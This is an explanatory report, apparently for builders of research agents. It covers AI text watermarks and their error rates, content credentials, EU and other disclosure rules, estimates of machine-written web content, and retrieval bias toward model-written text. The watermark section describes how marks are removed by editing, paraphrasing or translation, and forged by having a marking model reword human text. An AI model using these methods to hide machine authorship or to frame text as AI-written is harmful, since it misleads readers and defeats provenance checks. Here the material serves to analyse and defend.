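Dao and colleagues found that the actual false positive rate of a watermark test can be far higher than the stated rate. These tests appeal to people who worry about false accusations because the stated rate seems to be derived mathematically rather than measured on a sample of human writing.

One reason is that the stated false positive rate is often an average over all possible keys, while a company uses only one. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company with a bad key will wrongly flag 10%. Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys for each method and tested each key on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. With the green-list method and a target rate of 1%, about one key in ten flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text. A bad key's green lists happen to contain common word pairs, which raises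 the score of nearly everything people write.

SynthID-Text and textGrain choose each list or score from the preceding four tokens. Four-token sequences recur less often, so this problem mostly goes away. In Dao and colleagues' reconstruction of textGrain, the average stayed near 1% on every collection, and at most 4.5% of keys exceeded 1.5%.

No formula gives the false positive rate of SynthID-Text's trained detector, so its users set the threshold by running it on a sample of unmarked text. This works as long as later texts resemble the sample. After Dao and colleagues set the threshold on general web text, the detector met its target false positive rate on new text from the same collection. On Python code, it missed the target with all 1,000 keys and on average wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples. Across the 12 collections, nearly all keys met the target on about half and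 nearly all missed it on the rest. The errors also grew as the test texts became newer than the sample. Open Pangram had similar trouble with web templates after doing well on a benchmark.

These results may not describe the systems that companies actually run. Google has not said which detector it uses, and Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report. They propose a stricter threshold. To be confident of a 1% false-positive rate with one fixed key, the test should flag a text only if its score would occur by chance at most 0.0025% of the time. This barely reduces textGrain's detection rate on 1,000-token passages but reduces it more on short ones. The method does not work for SynthID-Text's trained detector, which has no formula for calculating that probability.

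### Removing and forging a mark

Light editing leaves most watermarks detectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text made entirely of green tokens, with half the vocabulary green. Someone who knows the scheme changes 200 tokens to do as much damage as possible. Each change can spoil two tokens, because it also alters the next green list, so 600 green tokens remain. The z-score is still (600 − 500)/√250, or 6.3. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing about a quarter of its tokens.

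Real watermarks are weaker than this because the model usually picks some tokens outside the green list. OpenAI found that changing a quarter of the words cut textGrain's detection rate to 17%. Studies that Nemecek and colleagues review found that paraphrasing the text with a second model also greatly weakens watermarks, and that translating it removes them.

Better engineering can raise the cost of removal, but *Watermarks in the Sand* argues that it can't make a mark permanent. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves an impossibility result for any secret-key watermark, including ones that nobody has invented yet, on two assumptions:

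- The attacker can judge how good a piece of text is as an answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality high.

The attacker makes one small change after another, discarding any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text resembles a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt. The detector can't flag many of those answers without also flagging unmarked text. A watermark needs a low false positive rate to be useful, so the altered text can escape detection.

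The proof requires that small changes can eventually lead from any good answer to any other. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which restates the theorem and its conditions, calls this requirement irreducibility. The attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of changes and the minimum quality the attacker will accept. If the attacker accepts only answers of at least median quality, that chance is limited to roughly half of its maximum. The theorem therefore rules out an unremovable watermark under these assumptions but does not show that removal is easy. The practical results are more relevant to a publisher with a motive to hide its use of AI. Such a publisher can paraphrase the text with an unmarked model in one extra step, or avoid that step by using an unmarked model from the start.

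People can also put a mark where it doesn't belong. The European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for a technique's reliability. Someone with the key could produce false marks directly, and someone without it might learn part of the pattern from a large amount of marked text. It is easier to ask a model that marks its output to reword or translate a person's text, because the result carries a genuine mark. A campaigner could run the ministry's road-safety report through Claude, post the result, and announce that the ministry's report was AI-generated. An agent that compared the copy with the report on the ministry's site would see that the wording differed.

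### What a mark or its absence shows

A watermark test looks for one company's key, so finding no mark doesn't show whether another company's model wrote the page. The table uses the measured detection rates and stated false positive rates. It assumes that 27.5% of pages are machine-written, as in the earlier examples, and that the company whose mark the agent is testing for produced 5% of all pages, which is a made-up figure. It also assumes that text from other models sets off false alarms as often as human text does.

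| Test | Marked texts caught | False positive rate | If a mark is found, chance that the company's model wrote the page | If none is found, chance that any model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, 200 tokens | 98.4% | 0.003% | 99.9% | 24% |
| textGrain, psychology, 400 tokens | 95% | 1% | 83% | 24% |
| Public SynthID-Text, prose, 400 tokens | 59% | 1% | 76% | 25% |
| textGrain, a quarter of words changed | 17% | 1% | 47% | 27% |

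Finding a mark raises the 5% chance at least ninefold in every row. Finding no mark barely lowers the 27.5% chance that some model wrote the page, and even a test that never missed a mark would lower it to no less than 24%. The last row also shows how much the value of a found mark as evidence depends on the error rates. If the actual false positive rate were a third, as it was for SynthID-Text's trained detector on Python code, a found mark could raise the 5% chance to 14% at most.

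A mark also shows less about authorship than the table suggests. A model leaves one whenever it chooses enough of the words, so under the earlier distinction between a text's creator and its editor, the mark is evidence about the editor. According to Anthropic, its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the spelling, it chooses too few words to leave a detectable mark, but a translation by Claude is fully marked even if every fact in it came from a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press officers that using Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could mark the releases as AI text.

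An agent that finds a mark should treat it like a detector's flag, as evidence about where the page's wording came from rather than whether the page is accurate. If two pages carry the same company's mark, the agent also has reason to suspect that they share errors.

Automatically discounting marked pages would also penalize mainly the publishers who are open about machine authorship, because those who want to conceal it can avoid the mark.

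### Content credentials

A content credential gives more detail than a watermark. It follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group that had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Suppose the insurer uses Claude to draw a chart of road deaths. In outline, the credential works like this:

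1. The software writes down a set of claims about the file, such as which tool made it and what edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out different if anyone changed the file.
3. It signs the claims and the hash with a private key. An attached certificate identifies the key's owner.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list.

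If all the checks succeed, the agent knows that the named signer issued these claims about this exact file. If someone alters the chart afterwards, the hash no longer matches. Nobody can produce a valid signature in the signer's name without the private key, so a credential is much better evidence of origin than a watermark score.

The signature does not show that the chart is accurate. If Claude drew a bar for 1,642 deaths where the table has 1,624, the software would hash and sign the file in the same way. Anthropic's credential records that Claude made or processed a file, but it includes nothing about the user. An OpenAI help page also says that its provenance signals do not identify who created a file or why. The agent still has to find out who published the chart and whether it is right.

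Signatures would be more informative to an agent if publishers added their own. If a transport ministry signed its annual table, an agent could confirm that a copy on another site was complete and unaltered. The signature would establish only that the figures came from the ministry, so the agent's trust in them would depend on what it knows about the ministry.

Credentials currently offer little help with the text of web pages. Anthropic attaches them to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG images, and relies on the watermark for text. OpenAI's public verification tool accepts images and audio. A credential on the insurer's chart therefore doesn't cover the paragraph beside it.

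A text watermark survives when someone pastes a passage into another page, because it is in the words themselves. A credential is metadata attached to the file, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all strip or break it. For this reason OpenAI now puts both a credential and an invisible SynthID watermark in its images. A research agent's own tools can also discard credentials. If the browsing tool passes the model only a summary of the page's text, the model does not receive any credentials attached to the page's images, so the tool has to check them when it downloads the files.

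A missing credential is very weak evidence about a file's origin. The file may be older than the credential system, someone may have saved it in another format, or the software that made it may never have added credentials. OpenAI's tool reports no conclusion when it finds nothing. The Next Web adds that many makers of image generators have little incentive to adopt the standard, and that the less scrupulous ones are the most likely not to.

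### Disclosure labels and the law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two duties that matter to an agent reading the web. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Those who use these systems to publish text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. CEPA, a think tank, gives politics, public health, security and the economy as examples of such matters.

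The duty to disclose does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the list of public-interest topics doesn't automatically include ordinary marketing, so the insurer could probably publish its boast about its customers without a label. Its road-death summary is more likely to need one, because Barnes & Thornburg advises a closer look at public reports that touch on consumer safety. But an employee's review could exempt that page as well.

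Given this exception, if publishers followed the rule exactly, a label on a public health article would mean that nobody had taken editorial responsibility for it, while an unlabelled article could be human-written or machine-written and reviewed. The label would then indicate a lack of human supervision, which a detector or a watermark can't reveal. In practice, cautious publishers may label reviewed articles too, and careless ones may label nothing, so an agent should treat a label as a reason to look for a named editor or a corrections page.

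A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet the first duty. OpenAI announced its support in June 2026 in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem*, and about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed by the time Article 50 took effect. The code accepts watermarking as one way of marking text and commits signatories to providing detection. Nemecek and colleagues criticise it for not specifying a shared detector, a common test of accuracy or an independent audit. The law gives providers a transition period for systems launched before August 2026, so even text from a company that complies fully may carry no mark.

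Other jurisdictions divide the work differently:

- China requires both visible labels and hidden ones. For each type of content, its national standard specifies where the visible label must appear and what information it must contain, as the Future of Life Institute describes.
- California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but CEPA notes that it does not cover text.
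- The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI-generated content, though Congress has considered one.

An agent that finds no label on an American page therefore learns almost nothing about who wrote it. On a Chinese page, a missing label is stronger evidence that a person wrote the text, provided the publisher obeys the rules and the agent sees the original page. Someone who copies an article to another site can easily omit the visible label, and a hidden label in a file's metadata is lost as easily as a content credential.

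An agent can usually believe a label that says AI wrote a page, because publishers seldom gain from saying so when it isn't true. They would have more reason to label pages falsely if agents began to reward labels, for instance by treating disclosure as a sign of honesty and ranking labelled pages higher.

More detailed labels, such as the supervision labels that Bandara and colleagues propose, could help agents more by distinguishing an article that an editor checked from one that another agent posted automatically. But the cryptographic record behind such a label could prove only who made it and that nobody has changed it since. A publisher running an unsupervised agent could still claim the highest level of supervision, so the claim would deserve weight mainly where someone has been able to check the publisher's earlier claims.

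## How much of the web, and of what agents cite, is machine-written

An agent that opens an unfamiliar page has few marks or labels to show whether a machine wrote it, so it has to start from the base rate of machine writing for pages of that kind. Recent surveys' estimates of the machine-written share range from 10% to 50%, mainly because the surveys counted different pages. In studies of what AI search engines cite, the share ranges from 7% to 43%, depending on the engine and the question. Researchers know much less about whether machine-written pages are less accurate. The one broad survey that tested this found no rise in factual errors, but the test was small.

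### Four surveys of the web

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web roughly once a month. The pages came from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. They sampled each tier separately, because a simple random sample would have included few pages from the best-known sites, and weighted the results to match the whole archive. The estimated share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that, reaching 24% in August 2026.

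*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used only the English pages from the same archive. It ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 random pages from each of 49 scans. The detector flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. They took monthly samples of English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, one page per site, and ran a commercial version of Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. By the first half of 2025, Pangram classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

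The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl and averages the results of three detectors. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. An earlier version of the study gave slightly higher figures. It used a single detector, Surfer, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

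| Survey | Pages counted | Text that counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
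| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site, early 2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | More than half generated or assisted | 50% |

### Correcting for detector errors

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that are machine-written, because the detector misses some machine-written pages and wrongly flags some human-written ones. If p is the true share, the flagged share is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate. Solving for p gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

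true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, roughly what Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English-only pages. If it flags 20% of a sample, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.20 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.155 / 0.675, or 23%. The flagged share is too low because the detector misses more machine-written pages than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

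Open Pangram has a false positive rate of 28.5% on bilingual pages. If it flagged 35% of them as machine-written, the true share would be 0.065 / 0.435, or about 15%, so the uncorrected figure would be more than twice the true share.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English text from 2023 models, so the correction nearly triples the flagged share. If the detector catches 60% of current non-English AI text, the 17% estimate for pages without English should be closer to 10%, ignoring false positives. Visokay and colleagues partly allow for this by estimating the error rates and the true share together, so their 95% interval for the overall figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes uncertainty about the detectors.

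Correcting for a detector's errors changes an estimate little when those errors are rare. Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.1% of articles written by recent models. Adjusting for these rates lowers the latest figure from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the articles used to measure the miss rate were entirely machine-written, which is the easiest kind to detect.

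### Why the estimates differ

Page age explains much of the difference between these estimates. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, so AI text is less common among all pages than among new ones. The two Pew figures, 10% and 35%, are consistent if about a quarter of English pages date from after ChatGPT's release. This is a rough check, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and they may not be typical. Page age also explains how AI text can spread faster across the web while its share of new articles stays at half. Each month's new pages raise the overall share as long as they contain more AI text than the existing ones.

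The surveys of new pages also sample different mixes of publishers. Graphite included only pages with a publication date and article markup, which publishers add largely to help search engines. These publishers may also be more likely to produce articles cheaply with a model. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a local dog-walking service counted as much as a national newspaper, and small sites tend to contain more AI text.

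Edited text probably explains less, since all four surveys count at least some of it, though their cut-offs differ. The Pew study counted any page that scored 0.2 or more on Open Pangram's scale from 0 to 1, while Graphite mostly required more than half of an article to be generated or assisted. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* cautions that any two-way split oversimplifies, because a person may use a model to outline, draft or edit an article. But in Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles, and GPTZero labelled only 6.4% as mixed.

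The difference between the two surveys of all pages is the hardest to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages in August 2026, over three times the Pew figure for English pages a month earlier, although both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. The correction for errors explains little of the gap, because with the error rates above, 32.8% corresponds to a flagged share of about 27%, still far above Pew's 10%.

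The choice of pages accounts for more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, and their criteria removed 42% of the pages in the archive. If the Pew sample included a similar proportion of pages that failed those criteria, and the detector flagged none of them, 27% would fall to about 15%. The Pew cut-off also seems to have been stricter. It flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study, so it probably missed more machine-written pages.

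Pew checked its result by running a commercial version of Pangram on 62,370 pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages and gave similar totals. But because each detector flagged only a few pages, they would have agreed on about 90% by chance, so the 96% is weaker evidence than it seems.

The higher estimate is probably more useful for an agent, because a page with almost no text seldom answers a question. Neither survey covers pages behind logins or inside apps, and Common Crawl misses much of social media.

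### Where machine-written text is most common

An agent can do better than a single base rate for the whole web, because the share varies greatly between kinds of page. These are the estimates by Visokay and colleagues for August 2026:

| Kind of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
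| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The most central tier contains about one site in 100,000, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The least central tier contains 90% of sites, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The two least central tiers together accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

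Differences in language, page length and type of address explain little of the gap between tiers. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted every tier to the same mix of these, the estimates were 11.1% for the top tier and 26.7% for the bottom one. The same kind of adjustment narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 percentage points to 18.9. The adjusted .gov figure is less certain because it depends on predictions for kinds of pages that are rare on government sites.

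Pew's figures for .gov and .edu are both around 1%, compared with 4.6% for .org and 9.4% for .com. The ranking is similar to the other survey's, but the .gov figure for early 2026 comes from 669 pages. The detector flagged about five of them, so one or two more would have changed the figure noticeably.

In the road-deaths example, the ministry's page would start with roughly a 6% chance of containing AI text if it resembles other government pages. The insurer's page, which is in English on a .com address, would start at 30% or more, or about 50% if it is a new article. A builder can look up a site's rank because Common Crawl publishes its map of links between sites.

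### What AI search engines cite

Search results aren't a random sample of the web, so the share of machine-written pages an agent sees can be higher or lower than the share on the web. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos put 712 English questions about health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from collections of what people had asked other AI systems. The researchers used a program to type them into each service's website, because API answers can differ from what users see.

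The four services cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 73% of them. Of those with extractable text, Pangram rated 16% as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The researchers excluded another 1.4% labelled "Possibly AI", because the label could mean either mixed authorship or low confidence in the classification.

The true share may be higher than 16%. Pangram failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If all 105 were machine-written, correcting for that miss rate and assuming no false positives raises the estimate from 16% to 23%. Some of the articles may have been human-written, which would make this correction too large.

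The share of machine-written sources varied much more by service than by topic. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The share was 16% for health, 13% for the environment and 11% for politics.

Most machine-written sources were on sites that the services seldom cited. The 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the machine-written pages. Blocking a short list of sites would therefore remove few of these pages. Disclosure labels would not have helped either, since the researchers found no statement about AI use on any of the 200 flagged pages they checked by hand.

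### How credible the cited sources are

Among the 25 most-cited sites, government sites received 33% of citations, Wikipedia 15%, academic sites 15%, and Reddit and YouTube together 9%. The government figure includes PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles hosted by the US National Institutes of Health. PubMed Central received about 14% of the top 25's citations, so many of the citations to government sites are to scientific papers. It was also one of the two main sources of flagged pages on government sites. An agent that gave every page on a .gov address the credibility of a government statement would misjudge pages that the government hosts but didn't write.

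The less-cited sites are harder to assess. The services cited 59% of all sites only once, and nobody has rated most of them for reliability. One site with 28 flagged pages calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says it isn't always accurate.

Agents may also have trouble getting access to good sources. *Synthetic Sources?* cites a 2025 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, which reported that reputable news sites were more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. It also reviews earlier audits, including one from 2025 by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, which found that AI search engines often answered when they should have declined, and sometimes invented links or cited the wrong source. An agent therefore has to check both that a cited page is reliable and that it contains the claim.

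### Why Graphite's figure for ChatGPT is so much higher

Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* (2026) reports that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, rising to 42.7% in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos found 7.3%. Three differences explain most of this gap.

The 7.3% is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they could extract text from about 73% of ChatGPT's sources, as they could overall, the share among the pages they tested was about 10%.

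The questions were also very different. Most of Graphite's were about comparing products, businesses or other named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Marketers target these questions because an answer can bring in customers. In January the AI share was 41.1% for comparison questions and 20.6% for what Graphite calls editorial questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. By June the figures were 45.8% and 27.5%.

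Graphite also counted a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labelled it "Mixed". If mixed pages were as common among the citations as in Graphite's survey of articles (6.4%), excluding them would lower the January figure for editorial questions to about 14%. That is not far from 10%, given that the detectors and topics differ.

ChatGPT's citations therefore seem to include a smaller share of machine-written pages than the English web does when people ask about politics, health or the environment, and a larger share when they ask what to buy. Before reading a page, an agent should assume it is more likely to be machine-written if the question is a product comparison than if it is one like the question about road deaths.

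Graphite has a stake in the subject because it advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out. The firm explains how it classified pages and reports separate results by question type, which makes the comparison above possible. But its choice of questions reflects its business, so the overall figure of about 40% is a poor guide to what people see when they ask about other things.

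Graphite's earlier study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, also found much lower shares. In it, 14% of articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated, as were 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The difference between 18% and 38.9% doesn't show that the share doubled, because the earlier study counted only articles and combined two services.

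Graphite's June figure of 42.7% could now be too high, because ChatGPT may have since changed how it chooses sources. Searchable, a company that tracks how AI answers treat brands, reports in *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* that on 8 August 2026 the number of pages ChatGPT showed it had consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. The share of its searches limited to a named site rose from 0.2% to 18%. Regulators and standards bodies made up more of what it read, and review sites that earn commission on sales made up less. However, ChatGPT may simply have begun to show more of its existing research.

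### Whether machine-written pages are less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues surveyed American adults, most of whom believed that the spread of AI text had exposed them to more false information. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page. They recruited 50 people online to look for evidence and mark each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. They then compared the share of claims marked as refuted with the amount of AI text in each month's sample.

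The correlation was −0.19, so months with more AI text had slightly fewer refuted claims. A correlation at least this strong would arise 27% of the time if there were no relationship. The study therefore found no evidence that AI text had made the web less accurate.

The test was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Each person checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight per month. If 10% of checkable claims on human-written pages were false and 20% on machine-written ones, the overall error rate would have risen only from 10% to 13.5% as AI text grew from nothing to 35% of new pages. With fewer than 40 claims per month, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about 5 points. Even with more than 30 months of data, such a test would detect the doubled error rate only about one time in five. The slightly negative result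 counts somewhat against a large increase in errors.

The study also compared months rather than individual pages, so other changes between 2022 and 2025 could have hidden an effect. A direct test would compare errors on flagged and unflagged pages about the same subjects.

The count would also have missed some false claims. If a model invented an award for a local roofing firm, a checker would probably find nothing about it and choose "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. This matters because small sites contain the most AI text, and claims about them are often hard to check. The average could also hide large differences between a business that uses a model to describe its services and a site that publishes hundreds of unreviewed health articles a day.

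Dolezal and colleagues found that pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, on the study's measure. Some of that similarity may come from covering similar subjects, but it is another reason not to treat agreement among these pages as independent support. They also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment, so an agent should be careful about treating a favourable tone as evidence that a product is good. The number of links to other sites did not fall significantly as AI text spread, so agents can still often trace where a claim came from.

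None of the surveys gives the figures an agent would need to calculate a likelihood ratio for a machine-written page. The earlier example assumed that machine-written pages were three times as likely as human-written ones to assert a false claim. The evidence from the web doesn't support a gap that wide, though it can't rule one out for particular kinds of site. A builder whose agent often researches road safety could measure the gap by collecting a few hundred pages that give official casualty figures, running a good detector on them, and comparing every figure with the ministry's table.

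## Experiments on models reading machine-written pages

Even when machine-written pages are as accurate as human-written ones, an agent can rely on them too much if its tools favour them. A retrieval system or model has a source bias if it favours machine-written text over human-written text with the same content. Search tools often show this bias after developers train them on examples of relevant passages. Models show it strongly when choosing between product descriptions, but a test of a model grading passages for relevance found none. Two sets of simulations from 2026 suggest what could happen as machine-written pages accumulate. In one set, answers stayed about as accurate while most of the sources became machine-written. In the other, a model that read its own earlier answers began to give the same answer nearly every time.

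### The first results on source bias

Many search tools for language models use dense retrieval. A neural network turns the query and each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and the tool ranks passages by how well their vectors match the query's. In 2024 Dai and colleagues took two collections of passages, had the model Llama 2 rewrite each passage without changing its meaning, and put both versions in one pool. The dense retrievers they tested tended to rank the rewritten version higher.

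*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the main results. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the retriever ANCE ranked the human-written version of a relevant passage first for 15% of queries and the rewritten version first for 25%.

*Perplexity Trap* (2025) explained the bias by arguing that retrievers overrate predictable text. Models usually write more predictably than people, so their version of a passage would score higher even if it contained the same facts. Later evidence has weakened this explanation. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers' own networks, predictability matched relevance about as often as expected by chance.

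### How training can teach the preference

Xion and Nejdl noticed that all the retrievers in the first tests had also been trained on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. They therefore compared four retrievers before and after such training. The table shows how often two of them, Contriever and E5, put the human-written or the model-written version of a relevant passage first.

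| Retriever and collection | Before: human version | Before: model version | After: human version | After: model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | 28% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 24% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| E5, SciFact | 5% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| E5, Natural Questions | 33% | 20% | 26% | 35% |

The human-written version did better in three of the four rows before training, but the model-written version did better in all four afterward. The "after" figures for E5 are for the released model, which its developers had also trained on other labelled data. But model-written text also did better with all four retrievers when they were trained on MS MARCO alone.

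Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers whose developers had trained them mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and 61 of those differences were statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Huang, Bi and colleagues propose that the preference arises as follows:

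1. During training, the retriever sees a query, a passage that people marked as relevant, and other passages that they didn't. It learns to give the marked passage a higher score.
2. The marked passages also tend to be more predictable and to use slightly more specific words than the others.
3. The retriever can therefore improve its training results partly by rewarding those qualities, whatever the query.
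4. Model-written text tends to have the same qualities, so it gets a higher score too.

Predictability and specific wording can only be a small part of what the retrievers learn. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, predictability explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. But rewriting a passage with a model shifted the passage's vector in a consistent direction, which resembled the one separating marked from unmarked passages.

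To test the explanation, Huang, Bi and colleagues changed which passages the retriever learned to reject. In one version, these were all passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so they no longer differed much in style from the passages it learned to accept. Model-written text then made up 51% of the top five results, with higher positions weighted more, compared with 55% after standard training. An unbiased retriever would give 50%, because the pool contained equal numbers of model-written and human-written passages. The change also made the retriever worse at finding relevant passages.

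A second remedy needs no retraining. If v is a passage's vector and n is a vector of length 1 in the average direction from human-written to model-written text, the system replaces v with:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

The correction removes the part of the vector that points in the model-written direction. Across five retrievers, 10% to 67% of the original bias remained. A builder who runs a private search index could apply it, but an agent that uses a commercial search engine can't.

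The bias is usually modest, and Huang, Bi and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor rather than the only cause. A shift from 50% to 55% would seldom keep an agent from finding the ministry's table, but it could change which of two similar summaries of the table the agent reads first.

### Word-matching search and the agent's own queries

Older search methods, such as BM25, score a page by the words it shares with the query and give rarer words more weight. In early studies, these methods favoured human-written text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that this preference depends on who wrote the query.

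Researchers had one model rewrite the documents in eight collections and another rewrite the queries, then tested four word-matching methods. With the original human queries, all 32 combinations of method and collection favoured human-written documents. With the rewritten queries, that preference weakened in every case and reversed in 16. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two documents, the score for BM25, one of the four methods, went from 0.12 to −0.02, on a scale where 1 means a complete preference for human text and −1 for model text.

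The reason is that models and people choose different words. Models tend to write "significant" where a person would write "important", and "typically" where a person would write "mostly". For one of the four methods, Huang, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the average score of a collection of documents:

average score ≤ Σ P(query word) × log P(query word) − KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the mix of words in the documents differs from the mix in the queries, and is 0 when the two mixes are identical. The first term depends only on the queries, so the limit is highest for documents that use words in the same proportions as the queries. In the tests, the difference in KL between the two kinds of document closely predicted each method's preference, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

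This matters for agents because they write their own queries. If a user asks why fewer people are dying on the roads, an agent may search for "factors contributing to declining traffic fatalities", which is also how a model might title an article on the subject. Searching with the user's words as well would take little extra work and might bring up different pages. The study reworded existing questions, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for queries that agents write.

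### Grading passages and choosing products

After retrieval, a language model often reads the results and decides which to use. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether a model grades passages more generously when another model has rewritten them. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs that human assessors had already graded, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions for relevance. Low grades were slightly more common for the rewritten passages than for the originals. Balog and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models from the same company.

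They did find that models strongly favoured rankings produced by other models. On one set of queries, they compared the best model-based ranker with an ideal ranking built from the human assessors' grades. The ideal ranking scored 0.89 and the model's ranking 0.75 under the human grades, but 0.86 and 0.95 under Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades. The ideal ranking was bound to win under the grades it came from, but the size of the reversal shows that the models agreed with one another about relevance more than they agreed with people. A model that checks an agent's search results may therefore miss errors it shares with a similar model that ranked them.

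Models clearly preferred machine-written text when choosing between two descriptions of the same thing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description written by a person and others written by models. Five models chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to recommend. The models saw each pair in both orders because some tend to pick whichever option comes first. People made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written the descriptions. The table shows how often each group chose the model-written version.

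| Item described | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
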